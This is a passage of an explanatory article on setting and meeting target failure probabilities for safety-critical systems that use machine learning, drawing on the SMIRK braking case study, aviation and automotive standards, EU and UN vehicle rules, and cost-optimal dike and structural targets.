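# Target failure probabilities for safety-critical systems that use machine learning, and how to meet them at acceptable cost

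## What a failure probability means for a machine-learning component

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure people or damage property or the environment, such as an aircraft's flight controls, a car's brakes or a reactor's shutdown system. No such system is perfectly safe. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes safety engineering as reducing risk below a level that society tolerates. Engineers and regulators often state that level as a target failure probability, the highest they will accept. A failure probability is the chance that the system fails dangerously per demand, hour, mile or year of use. Machine learning, in which a program's behaviour comes from data instead of hand-written rules, now does part of the work in such systems, much of it recognising objects in camera images.

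SMIRK is a small example with unusually complete documentation. A Swedish research project built this pedestrian braking system for use only in a driving simulator, and published its whole safety argument as *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). A radar tracks objects ahead of the car. When the car is less than four seconds from hitting one, the software passes the latest camera image to a neural network, a program whose millions of numerical settings come from training on examples. The network draws a box around any pedestrian it finds. Further checks, which use a second network, reject images that look unlike the training data. If the detection passes these checks, the car brakes at full force. The machine-learning component consists of the two networks and the software around them.

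SMIRK is designed for a narrow set of conditions, which regulations call an operational design domain: single-lane country roads, clear daylight, speeds up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Within these conditions, the developers found two hazards that can kill. The system can fail to detect a pedestrian, or it can brake when nothing is in the way, which they call ghost braking.

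### Failures weighted by how often they come up

How likely is a miss? That depends on which inputs the detector fails on and on how often those inputs turn up. The second ingredient is the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs that the system meets in use. Write $P(x)$ for the probability of input $x$, and let $F(x)$ be 1 if the system fails dangerously on $x$ and 0 if it does not. The failure probability is then

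$$P_f = \sum_x F(x)\,P(x).$$

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives this sum for software that runs on demand. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) gives it for neural networks in aircraft, counting every incorrect output as a failure.

SMIRK's test results show how much the profile matters. In 135,139 simulated images with a pedestrian, the detector missed 191, or 0.14%. But 778 of those images showed a pedestrian at the edge of the frame, partly cut off, and there it missed 169, or 22%. In all the other images together it missed 22, about 0.016%. So if a share $w$ of the images in real use shows a cut-off pedestrian, the miss probability per image is

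$$0.217\,w + 0.00016\,(1-w).$$

In the test set $w$ was 0.6%, which reproduces the 0.14% miss rate. On a road where $w$ is 10%, the same network misses 2.2% of images, fifteen times as many. The 0.14% therefore depends on both the detector and the mix of images that the developers' scripts produced, and nobody had measured that mix on a road. More generally, Zhao points out that two people can run the same program and face different failure probabilities, because one of them repeatedly uses inputs that trigger its faults.

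### Distance to failure

A verdict of "failed" or "did not fail" throws away how close the system came. Engineers keep that information in a limit-state function, $g(x)$, which is positive when the system is safe and zero or negative when it fails. For inputs that vary continuously the sum becomes an integral of the profile's density $\pi$ over the failure region, the form that *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) uses:

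$$P_f = \int_{g(x)\le 0} \pi(x)\,dx.$$

In SMIRK the smallest distance between car and pedestrian during a run can serve as $g$. The developers ran 25 pedestrian scenarios through the complete system. The detector recognised the pedestrian at the first opportunity in all 25, and the car still hit two of them, who had started only 15 and 20 metres away. Perfect detection did not make the system safe. In the other 23 runs the smallest gap ranged from 1 metre to 36, a difference that a count of collisions hides. (Two collisions in 25 runs is no estimate of the failure probability, by the way. The testers chose the scenarios to cover combinations of speed, distance and angle, with no regard to how often each occurs.)

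Failure probabilities have many zeros, so structural engineers often restate them as a reliability index, $\beta$. *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (2026) gives the standard definition, $\beta = -\Phi^{-1}(P_f)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A probability of 0.14% corresponds to a $\beta$ of 3.0, one in 10,000 to 3.7 and one in a billion to 6.0.

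When $g$ follows a normal distribution, the benchmark case in *A Severity-Aware Reliability Index for Risk-Informed Structural Design* (2025), $\beta$ is the mean of $g$ divided by its standard deviation. For example, a hypothetical car that stops on average 12 metres short of the pedestrian, with a standard deviation of 4 metres, has a $\beta$ of 3 and hits the pedestrian in 0.13% of emergencies. Better brakes that add 4 metres to the average raise $\beta$ to 4 and cut collisions about fortyfold. With a camera-based system, the margin may not be normally distributed. Most runs may end with a comfortable margin, while in a few the detector misses the pedestrian and the car does not brake at all. The mean and standard deviation of the margin are then a poor guide to the failures, although the definition of $\beta$ through $\Phi^{-1}$ still holds.

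### Why a fixed network has a failure probability at all

A trained network that no longer learns in use is a fixed function, so it always gives the same output for the same image. It can therefore seem odd to speak of its failure probability, because it either fails on a given image or doesn't.

Software engineers argued about this long before neural networks. A researcher interviewed in *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* (2019) recalls that many experts thought probability models had no place in software, and that contractors insisted their software did not fail. Rushby's *Reliability of Monitored Systems* gives the usual answer, which is that a bug always causes a failure when the right circumstances arise, but those circumstances arise at random. In the sum above, $F(x)$ is fixed and $P(x)$ accounts for all of the randomness.

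The number of faults is therefore a poor guide to the failure probability. Zhao cites Adams's study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults each became active roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 of those faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, whereas removing one fault that becomes active every five years would prevent 0.2. Similarly, a collection of images that fool a detector can help estimate the failure probability only once someone has worked out how often such images occur.

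Some inputs, such as the images a 752-by-480-pixel camera might produce, are too numerous to list, so assessors describe the profile in coarser terms, for example "a child crossing from the left, 40 metres ahead". Many images fit that description, and the network may fail on some and succeed on others that look identical to a person. $F(x)$, which is 0 or 1 for a single image, then becomes the share of images fitting the description that lead to failure. Zhao calls the share on which the network succeeds "local probabilistic robustness" and warns that testing one typical image per description cannot reveal it.

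### Per demand, hour, mile and year

A system that acts only on demand has a failure probability per demand. For SMIRK, a demand is an imminent collision with a pedestrian. Ghost braking can happen anywhere on a journey, even with no pedestrian present, so a rate per mile or per hour suits it better. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) uses this approach for unintended braking, following the road-vehicle standard ISO 21448. Dividing the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the yearly number of rear-end collisions gives the average distance between collisions, to which an automatic brake can be compared.

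To convert one unit into another, an assessor has to know how much the system is used. Suppose a car covers 10,000 miles a year at an average of 25 miles per hour, which makes 400 hours, and suppose it meets two emergencies in that time. (These figures are invented.) If the brake fails in one emergency out of 1,000, then it fails

- 0.001 times per demand,
- 0.002 times per year,
- 0.0000002 times per mile ($2\times10^{-7}$),
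- 0.000005 times per hour ($5\times10^{-6}$).

A million such cars would have about 2,000 failures a year. All the figures except the first depend on how many emergencies a car meets. In a city where it met twenty instead of two, the other three figures would be ten times higher, even with the same brake.

Strictly, the last three figures are rates, meaning expected numbers of failures. If failures are independent and occur at a constant rate $\lambda$, the probability of at least one failure in time $t$ is $1-e^{-\lambda t}$. Multiplying the rate by the time gives nearly the same result unless failures are common. For the car above over 15 years, multiplication gives 3% and the formula gives 2.96%.

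The miss rate on single images is a much less safe basis for estimating the probability of failure over a whole encounter. SMIRK's camera delivers ten images a second, and its detector missed 0.17% of the images of pedestrians within 80 metres. If misses were independent, about 3 of the test's 101,564 sequences of five consecutive images should have contained two or more. The developers counted 216. Consecutive images are nearly alike, so a fixed network that misses one tends to miss the next. Pai acknowledges the same dependence in a runway-sign detector, and accepts the independence assumption for setting requirements but not for checking whether the detector meets them.

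### Chance variation and lack of knowledge

Rushby illustrates chance variation, which engineers also call aleatory uncertainty, with a coin that has a known probability of landing heads. Nobody can predict exactly how many heads 100 tosses will bring, and no amount of study helps. If the coin is bent and its probability of heads is unknown, the uncertainty about that probability is epistemic, meaning that it comes from lack of knowledge, and every further toss reduces it.

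A pedestrian detector's performance is uncertain both because of chance, such as who steps into the road tomorrow, and because we don't fully know which images the network fails on or how common they are. The failure probability measures only the uncertainty due to chance. Assessors express how well they know that probability separately, as confidence. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, keep the two apart by reasoning in steps, starting with chance variation.

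Zhao gives the example of accepting a customer-service chatbot only if the 95% upper confidence bound on serious failures is below 2.5% per conversation. Here 2.5% is the limit on the chatbot's failure probability, and 95% is the confidence with which the evidence must show that the chatbot meets it. A system may actually fail once in a million demands when the tests so far justify claiming only "less than once in a hundred". More tests narrow that gap, but they don't correct a wrong operational profile or a bad rule for deciding what counts as a failure. SMIRK's rule, for example, scores a detection as false when the predicted box overlaps too little with the true one, even though braking for that pedestrian would be the right response.

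Machine-learning engineers use "epistemic" and "aleatory" slightly differently, to describe uncertainty about a single prediction. According to the National Academies, epistemic uncertainty comes from too little training data, and aleatory uncertainty comes from noise and from things the sensors cannot detect, such as objects around a corner. A network's 99% certainty about one image does not justify 99% confidence in any claim about the network's failure probability.

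### Rigour for software, numbers for hardware

Aviation traditionally treats hardware and software differently. Hardware parts vary and wear out, so engineers can estimate how often they fail and compare the result with a numerical target. Software does not wear out, and Pai notes that the guidelines for airborne software deliberately avoid failure probabilities. They instead require a disciplined development process for finding and correcting errors, with more rigour where a failure would do more harm. DO-178C, the main guideline, sets 71 objectives for the most critical software.

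What has rigour to do with the chance of failure? The link is indirect, according to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014): rigorous work gives confidence that faults are rare, and from this people infer that failures will be rare too. The argument becomes clearer in symbols. Let $p$ be the probability that the software has no faults at all, and $q$ its failure probability per demand if it does have some. The chance that it survives $n$ independent demands is

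$$p + (1-p)(1-q)^n.$$

As $n$ grows, the second term approaches zero, leaving only the first. Software that is fault-free with probability 0.99 therefore has at least a 99% chance of surviving any number of demands, however large $q$ is.

For a learned detector, $p$ is zero because tests have found images that it misses, so the chance of handling $n$ demands without failure is $(1-q)^n$. If SMIRK's 0.14% applied to each demand, that chance would be 24% for 1,000 demands and less than 0.1% for 5,000. Littlewood and Rushby consider a claim of perfection plausible for an extremely simple component that has been extensively analysed, but SMIRK's detector, with about 7.5 million parameters, is not extremely simple.

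Rigorous development also starts from a specification, but a learned component's only specification is its training examples. The National Academies' committee points out that these examples are always incomplete, since no one can collect data for every combination of inputs. It mentions a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. A reviewer could have checked every line of that program against its requirements without finding the mistake.

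The numerical approach is difficult because machine-learning error rates are far above the usual targets for safety-critical systems. The National Academies' committee compares the 97.0% accuracy of a leading vision program on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with a common baseline for such systems, an error rate of one in a billion. The program's error rate is 30 million times higher, and the committee concludes that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close the gap. The comparison is loose, because the accuracy figure comes from a 2019 paper and counts errors per photograph, the committee gives no unit for the one-in-a-billion rate, and many wrong labels cause no harm. Even so, SMIRK's detector, with a single pedestrian to find in perfect simulated weather, missed one image in 700, and its requirements allowed it to miss 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.

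An average error rate can also make a learned component look safer than it is. Training usually minimises the average error, which favours common situations at the expense of rare ones. Cut-off pedestrians appeared in 0.6% of SMIRK's test images but accounted for 88% of its misses. In the National Academies' *Making machine learning safer in high stakes settings*, committee chair George Pappas attributes part of the problem to professional habit, saying that machine-learning researchers may be content with 95 or 97%. The committee's first finding is that the machine-learning and safety-engineering communities have different methods, standards and cultures, and that they must reconcile them.

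A measured failure probability applies only to the version tested, because retraining can change the output for any image, including those the old version got right. Yet the National Academies' committee wants systems in unpredictable surroundings to collect unfamiliar cases and retrain on them continually, so the evidence becomes outdated as the system improves. DNV's *Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, a position paper from a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, argues for continuous assurance partly for this reason. Freezing the network only partly solves the problem, because the operational profile can still drift.

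Pai expects aviation regulators to ask for both a level of development rigour and a numerical objective for the machine-learning component. Pai's own analysis includes the runway-sign detector's misses alongside hardware failures in the fault tree, the diagram engineers use to show how component failures combine to cause a system failure. Engineers conventionally leave software errors out of that diagram.

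## Target failure probabilities in regulations and standards

Aviation already has a numerical scale that any objective for a machine-learning component would have to fit. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ask designers of large aeroplanes to list the ways each system can fail and to classify each of these failure conditions by its worst effect. Failure conditions with worse effects must be rarer.

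| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | $10^{-3}$ |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | $10^{-5}$ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people on board | $10^{-7}$ |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | $10^{-9}$ |

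The FAA aligned its guidance with this scale in 2024. The probability given for minor failures is only a reference, and neither agency expects a calculation. Catastrophic failures must meet their target probability, and no single fault may cause one, however improbable that fault is.

The figure of one in a billion comes from accident records and a guess. Historically, large aeroplanes had about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe causes, and system failures were behind roughly a tenth of these. That gives $10^{-7}$ per hour for all systems together. Nobody can check such a total until every system on the aircraft has been through analysis, so the regulators assumed, by their own account arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions. They gave each an equal share:

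$$\frac{10^{-6}\times 0.1}{100}=10^{-9}.$$

The FAA's 2011 guidance for small aeroplanes applies the same reasoning to different inputs. Light single-engine aircraft had about one fatal accident per 10,000 hours, again with a tenth due to systems, and the FAA assumed ten potentially catastrophic conditions instead of 100. The resulting target is $10^{-6}$ per hour, a thousand times looser than for airliners, although the failure may kill everyone on board in both cases. These targets are therefore based on what each part of the industry had already achieved. They also depend on the assumed number of failure conditions. An airliner with 300 of them, all at the limit, would exceed the total that the regulators started from.

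### Plants, trains and cars

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The levels are defined by the probability of failure per demand for functions that have to act no more than once a year, and by the rate of dangerous failures per hour for functions that act more often or continuously.

| Level | Per demand | Per hour |
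|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| SIL 2 | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| SIL 4 | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

The columns differ by a factor of 10,000, which is roughly the number of hours in a year. A shutdown valve that has one demand a year and fails on one in 1,000 demands fails about $10^{-7}$ times per hour, so it is at the same point on both scales.

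Engineers choose the level by comparing how often harm would occur without the safety function to the frequency they can tolerate. Suppose that without an automatic shut-off, a tank would overflow with fatal results once in ten years, and the operator tolerates one such accident in 20,000 years. The shut-off may then fail on at most one demand in 2,000, which calls for SIL 3. The tolerable frequency must come from another source, such as the law, company policy or a comparison of the cost of safety with the harm it prevents.

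European railway engineers express the same idea through a tolerable hazard rate, which is always per hour. Their four levels use the same hourly bands. EU law also sets two design targets for technical functions whose failure can lead directly to an accident. The limit is $10^{-9}$ per operating hour if the accident would typically affect many people and kill several, and $10^{-7}$ if it would typically affect very few but could kill at least one. Because these targets are the same across the EU, a signalling system accepted in one member state doesn't need a new safety argument in another.

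For cars, ISO 26262 assigns each hazard a level from A to D based on how severe the harm would be, how often the dangerous situation comes up and how well a driver could control it. Random hardware failures that defeat a safety goal should stay below $10^{-8}$ per hour at level D and $10^{-7}$ per hour at levels B and C. Level A has no numerical target. Under the standard, these numbers are for comparing a new design with existing ones and have no absolute meaning.

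None of the ISO 26262 figures covers the pedestrians missed by SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system, because its processor correctly executed the trained network. Such misses fall under ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise without any fault. It expects the manufacturer to set an acceptance criterion but doesn't specify a number.

### The European Union's footnote

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* contains the closest thing in EU law to a numerical target for driverless vehicles. It sets the conditions for approving driverless vehicles that work within a predefined area, run between fixed hubs, or park themselves. Manufacturers must show that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk", defined as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The overall risk includes the risk from missed and false detections, even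 when no part has broken.

The manufacturer chooses the acceptance criteria but must consider accident data, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of technology, where these are available. A footnote gives the example of $10^{-7}$ fatalities per hour of operation, based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Manufacturers may use other metrics and methods if these show that the risk is not unreasonable.

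The footnote's figure is roughly the death rate of present-day human driving, or perhaps somewhat stricter. About 20,000 people die on EU roads each year. If the EU's fleet of about 250 million cars each ran for an hour a day, and other vehicles are ignored, that would be about $2\times10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of driving. A fleet of 100,000 driverless taxis, each running 5,000 hours a year, would meet the footnote's figure with 50 deaths a year.

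The footnote's figure counts deaths, so a designer has to convert it to a failure rate before applying it to a component. If a system fails dangerously $\lambda$ times per hour and each failure kills $d$ people on average, it causes $\lambda d$ deaths per hour. The hypothetical automatic brake that fails $5\times10^{-6}$ times per hour would meet the footnote's figure only if at most one failure in 50 killed someone and nothing else about the car ever killed anyone. Aviation's starting total for system failures was also $10^{-7}$ per hour, but it counted accidents, and one airliner accident can kill hundreds of people.

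The same regulation contains requirements of a completely different kind, which a vehicle either meets or doesn't. When another road user cuts in, for example, the vehicle must avoid a collision if the time to collision (the seconds until impact if nobody changes speed) is at least

$$\frac{v}{2b}+r+\frac{t}{2},$$

where $v$ is the difference in speed, $b$ the maximum braking, $r$ the time the system needs to start braking and $t$ the time the brakes need to reach full force. With the regulation's values of 6 m/s², 0.1 seconds and 0.3 seconds, a vehicle closing at 60 km/h must cope with any cut-in that leaves it 1.64 seconds. If it carries standing passengers, who would fall under hard braking, $b$ drops to 2.4 m/s² and the limit rises to 3.63 seconds. A vehicle must also avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h, at vehicle speeds up to 60 km/h.

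Such limits are easy to test, and testing them reveals bad designs early, but meeting them does not establish a failure probability. A vehicle that stops for the test dummy every time can still fail to stop for one in 700 real pedestrians.

In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules, mainly for automated valet parking. Until then, driverless vehicles had been approved under a small-series scheme that allowed at most 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year. To prepare for approvals of self-parking vehicles in unlimited numbers, the amendment adds technical requirements for them, including a top speed of 30 km/h. It does not change the annex that contains the $10^{-7}$ footnote.

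Its new collision requirement is that a self-parking vehicle must avoid *all* collisions with road users or obstacles that cut in, cross or lie in its path. The requirement states no probability, but taken literally it sets a target of zero, which no finite set of tests can confirm. In practice, the approval authority sets pass and fail criteria for a list of scenarios, such as an object on a ramp or behind a curve. The manufacturer specifies the smallest road user that the system has to detect, so it partly determines how strict the requirement is.

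### Three ways to show that the remaining risk is acceptable

*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) offers manufacturers voluntary guidance on the regulation, in which the number given is only an example. It was compiled for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, and experts from the Commission's motor-vehicle working group helped to draft it. The guidance stresses that the regulation prescribes no criterion or metric, and that deaths per kilometre, deaths per trip, injuries or collisions may suit a vehicle better than deaths per hour. It also says that robotaxis should be compared with taxis, and driverless trucks with trucks.

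The guidance acknowledges several weaknesses in the footnote's figure. The figure is an average over all EU traffic, so it does not represent any particular route or vehicle. Accident databases differ in what they include and how much goes unreported. They also cover all drivers, not just careful ones, and people involved in fatal crashes are not typical of careful drivers. Ciuffo and colleagues suggest that a manufacturer could compensate with a stricter threshold, and they consider it good practice to tighten the criteria over time. They accept expert judgement where the data are too coarse.

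They describe three ways of demonstrating that the remaining risk is acceptable, which manufacturers may combine.

**Simulated scenarios, weighted by frequency.** The manufacturer simulates many versions of each traffic scenario, adds realistic sensor limitations and weights the results by how often each scenario occurs. This is the sum over the operational profile, with scenarios in place of single inputs. As an invented example, suppose cut-ins happen twice an hour and each has a $2\times10^{-8}$ chance of ending in a death, while pedestrians step out once in 100 hours with a $5\times10^{-6}$ chance each. The total is $4\times10^{-8}+5\times10^{-8}=9\times10^{-8}$ deaths per hour, just under the footnote's figure. If pedestrians step out twice as often as assumed, the total rises to $1.4\times10^{-7}$ and the vehicle misses the target, even though its software hasn't changed.

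**Replay of recorded journeys.** The manufacturer takes complete logs from real test drives and simulates how a specific software version would have behaved on them. This estimates the rate and severity of collisions, which can be compared with human drivers' records. Near-collisions in the logs also supply new scenarios for the weighted simulations. The frequencies come from real traffic, which avoids some guesswork, but the logs contain only situations the test vehicles encountered.

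**Real-world tests of separate weaknesses.** Demonstrating a failure rate of $10^{-7}$ per hour by driving alone would take tens of millions of hours. If a dangerous failure requires several independent errors at once, the manufacturer can measure the rate of each error separately. Suppose a vehicle is allowed to fail in one pedestrian encounter out of 100,000, and fails only if its camera and radar both miss the person. If their misses are independent, each sensor can miss one pedestrian in 316, which testers can check in thousands of encounters instead of hundreds of thousands. But if the radar misses a tenth of the pedestrians that the camera misses, perhaps because both work poorly in heavy rain, the pair fails once in 3,160 encounters. That is about thirty times the allowed rate, and the separate tests would not reveal it.

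The guidance describes combining the risks of all scenarios into a global figure to compare with the threshold, but it also warns that simply adding up risks from rare conditions can lead to wrong conclusions. It recommends supporting the numbers with qualitative arguments. The frequencies are probably not known well enough for an assessor to rely entirely on the calculation.

### The United Nations rules

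In June 2026 the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle regulations adopted worldwide rules for automated driving in two parallel texts (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries under a 1998 agreement, including the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries under a 1958 agreement, most of which have an authority approve each vehicle type.

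Regulation 185 is not in force yet. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

The rules require a manufacturer to show the absence of unreasonable risk through a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. According to the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group, cited in session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the texts rely more on this argument, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring after approval than on strict pass/fail tests. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley, found no single performance metric that decides whether a vehicle is safe enough. The summary of the draft's provisions in *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road-safety agency NHTSA,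 contains no numerical target either.

Automated vehicles must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, UN News (2026) reported. Under the proposed guidance listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), the "competent and careful human driver" is a general concept, and manufacturers should explain how they apply it. They may build a model of such a driver, use accident data from a suitable population, or judge behaviour directly. The guidance does not favour any of these methods. According to the session reports in the same source, a vote on the guidance may follow in March 2027.

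A competent and careful driver is a stricter standard than the average driver. Suppose human driving causes $2\times10^{-7}$ deaths per hour, and drunk, speeding or distracted drivers account for a tenth of the hours but half of the deaths. The remaining drivers then cause about $1.1\times10^{-7}$ deaths per hour, slightly more than half the average. Manufacturers that define careful driving differently could reach quite different targets under the same regulation.

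The rules give no number. A fixed figure would let outsiders check whether a vehicle had met it and would stop manufacturers from choosing a comparison that favors them, but the same figure would be too lax for a slow shuttle on a private campus and perhaps too strict for a truck on a fast road.

Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a lawyer who write about automated vehicles, object to relying on any single measure of net risk. They would also require that automated vehicles follow industry safety standards, don't drive negligently and don't shift risk onto vulnerable people. A new fleet could shift risk while reducing total deaths by a fifth if, for example, it cut deaths among car occupants from 80 to 40 but doubled pedestrian deaths from 20 to 40. This is a better reason to set a separate target for each group at risk than to set no targets.

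Numerical targets may return through monitoring. At an October 2026 meeting, the European Commission presented tests of "safety performance indicators", measurements such as the distance to the vehicle ahead that might give warning before crashes occur. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the tests used recorded drives with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. Such indicators can show that a fleet is becoming more dangerous, but estimating a death rate from them would also require knowing the number of near-crashes per fatal crash, which may differ between human and automated driving.

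The EU's own target could become less important. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) predicts that the EU will incorporate the UN regulation into its approval system soon after its adoption.

### Should software have a number?

None of the older standards sets a target failure probability for software. An aircraft function whose failure would be catastrophic has a target of $10^{-9}$ per flight hour, but its software is assigned only an assurance level, A, and DO-178C expressly rules out inferring a failure rate from that level. IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 similarly prescribe techniques for software at each integrity level and apply their failure rates only to hardware.

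Defenders of this approach have good reasons. Software fails because of design mistakes, and no accepted method predicts how many remain or how often they will cause failures. Tests cannot directly show a failure rate as low as $10^{-9}$ per hour. An unsupported figure would also harm a safety analysis, because people would calculate with it. If a moderately rigorous process were taken to imply $10^{-5}$, a designer could multiply the figures for two such programs and claim $10^{-10}$, even though the same misunderstanding of the requirements might make both programs fail together.

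Not every industry accepted the conclusion. Assessors of the software-based reactor shutdown system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant used a probability of failure per demand. The requirement was originally one in 10,000, later relaxed to one in 1,000 after a new analysis of the whole plant. Testing can verify failure probabilities of that size.

Machine learning strengthens the case for numerical targets, because a learned detector is known to fail. Its developers routinely measure how often it does, and the people analysing the whole system need that rate. If a missed warning of an obstacle on the runway counts as a major failure, with a limit of $10^{-5}$ per flight hour, and such obstacles appear once in 10,000 flight hours, the detector may miss one in ten. A detector that misses 3% is therefore good enough, which an assurance level alone could not show. If the failure were catastrophic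 and obstacles were equally frequent, the detector could miss only one in 100,000, and the safety argument would also have to rest on other safeguards.

Two drafts bring this kind of measurement into aviation. EASA's Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 contains specifications for trustworthy AI and accepted ways of meeting them. ED-324/ARP6983, a joint project of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE, covers how to develop and certify aeronautical products that contain machine learning. Both combine measurable performance requirements for the trained model with a controlled process for data collection, training and verification. In its 2024 concept paper, the basis for its proposal, EASA had already asked applicants for a quantified bound on how much worse a model may perform on new data than on its training data.

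The drafts keep development rigour and add numbers to it. That rigour is still necessary because a miss rate means little unless someone controls the choice of test images. EASA opened its proposal for comment from November 2025 to February 2026 and planned a further proposal on applying the specifications in the different fields of aviation. EUROCAE and SAE were still working on their standard at that time. An EASA proposal is not binding until the agency adopts it, and an industry standard becomes a recognised route to approval only once a regulator accepts it.

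## Choosing a target by weighing the cost of safety

Most regulatory targets come from accident records or convention. Structural engineers can also derive a target from cost. They add the cost of safety to the cost of failures and look for the failure probability that makes the total lowest.

The method goes back to February 1953, when the sea broke through Dutch dikes and killed more than 1,800 people. The head of a hydraulics laboratory asked a group of mathematicians how high the dikes should be, and van Dantzig (1956) answered with a cost calculation in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*. On that coast, every extra 20 to 25 centimetres of dike height halved the yearly chance that the sea would rise above the dike. Every extra metre cost about the same to build, so each halving of the chance of a flood cost roughly the same amount.

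### The simplest case

Suppose that cutting the yearly failure probability $p$ by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7) always costs $a$. Getting from certain failure down to $p$ then costs $a\ln(1/p)$. If a failure costs $H$, the expected loss is $pH$ a year. Future losses count for less than present ones, because money set aside today earns interest, and at a discount rate $r$ a loss of $pH$ every year for ever is worth $pH/r$ today. The total is

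$$C(p)=a\ln\frac{1}{p}+\frac{pH}{r}.$$

Its slope, $-a/p+H/r$, is zero at the lowest point, so the best target is

$$p^*=\frac{ar}{H}.$$

With $a$ = €1 million, $r$ = 3% and $H$ = €300 million, $p^*$ is $10^{-4}$ per year. Both neighbouring powers of ten cost more:

| Yearly failure probability | Cost of safety | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | €6.9 million | €10.0 million | €16.9 million |
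| $10^{-4}$ | €9.2 million | €1.0 million | €10.2 million |
| $10^{-5}$ | €11.5 million | €0.1 million | €11.6 million |

At a failure probability of $10^{-4}$, the expected loss is €1 million. Cutting the probability by another factor of $e$ would cost €1 million but reduce the expected loss by only €0.63 million, so it isn't worth doing.

If $a$ falls tenfold, to €100,000, the best target also falls tenfold, to $10^{-5}$, and the cost of safety drops from €9.2 million to €1.2 million. Cheaper assurance therefore justifies a stricter target, and in this case the owner still spends less.

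TU Delft's *Optimization Example* applies the formula to South Holland with the Dutch flood commission's figures. Raising the dikes by a metre cost 40.1 million guilders, and each 0.33 metres cut the probability of a flood by a factor of $e$, so $a$ was 13.2 million. With a flood costing 24.2 billion guilders and a discount rate of 1.5%, the best target was about one flood in 125,000 years. Politicians settled on dikes that could withstand a water level expected once in 10,000 years.

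The calculation considered only water coming over the top of the dike. Decades later, a national study found that river dikes designed for a once-in-1,250-years water level often had a flood probability of around 1 in 100 per year, because the soil in or under them could give way first. A system that meets a cost-optimal target for one kind of failure may still be much more likely to fail in another way.

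### A table of targets for structures

Few designers do this calculation for each building. The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), an international group of specialists, did it for simple typical structures. JCSS's *Target Reliability* gives these yearly failure probabilities for collapse and similar failures:

| Relative cost of safety | Minor consequences | Moderate consequences | Large consequences |
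|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $10^{-3}$ | $5\times10^{-4}$ | $10^{-4}$ |
| Normal | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-5}$ | $5\times10^{-6}$ |
| Small | $10^{-5}$ | $5\times10^{-6}$ | $10^{-6}$ |

The committee measures consequences by the ratio of construction cost plus failure cost to construction cost alone. This ratio is typically below 2 for silos and masts, between 2 and 5 for offices and apartment buildings, and between 5 and 10 for hospitals and major bridges. If the ratio is above 10 and the losses are also large in absolute terms, the committee recommends a full cost-benefit analysis, which may show that the structure should not be built.

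Within each column, the target changes a hundredfold between the highest and lowest cost classes. This fits the formula, because the cost of extra safety relative to the fixed construction cost also differs by a factor of about 100 between those classes. Each class covers a factor of ten in this relative cost, according to *Reliability Based Design of Civil and Industrial Engineering Structures* (Bushinskaya and Timashev, 2023).

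The table excludes failures due to human error or ignorance. *Reliability requirements for structural engineering decision making* (Köhler, 2020) explains why the optimum can still be correct without them. The best beam thickness depends on how much an additional euro reduces the failure probability, so gross mistakes don't affect it if thicker beams don't prevent them. But this also means that a target of $10^{-5}$ is not a forecast that one building in 100,000 will collapse each year. A learned detector fails mainly because of what its developers did not know or did not put in the training data, so the committee's numbers cannot simply be copied to it, though the method may still be useful.

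### A minimum for saving lives

The cost calculation protects people only to the extent that $H$ includes their deaths. A company that expects to pay little compensation will find a lax target optimal. Fischer, Barnardo-Viljoen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Optimal and acceptable reliabilities for structural design* that the JCSS targets, which come from minimising cost, don't guarantee that the risk to life is acceptable.

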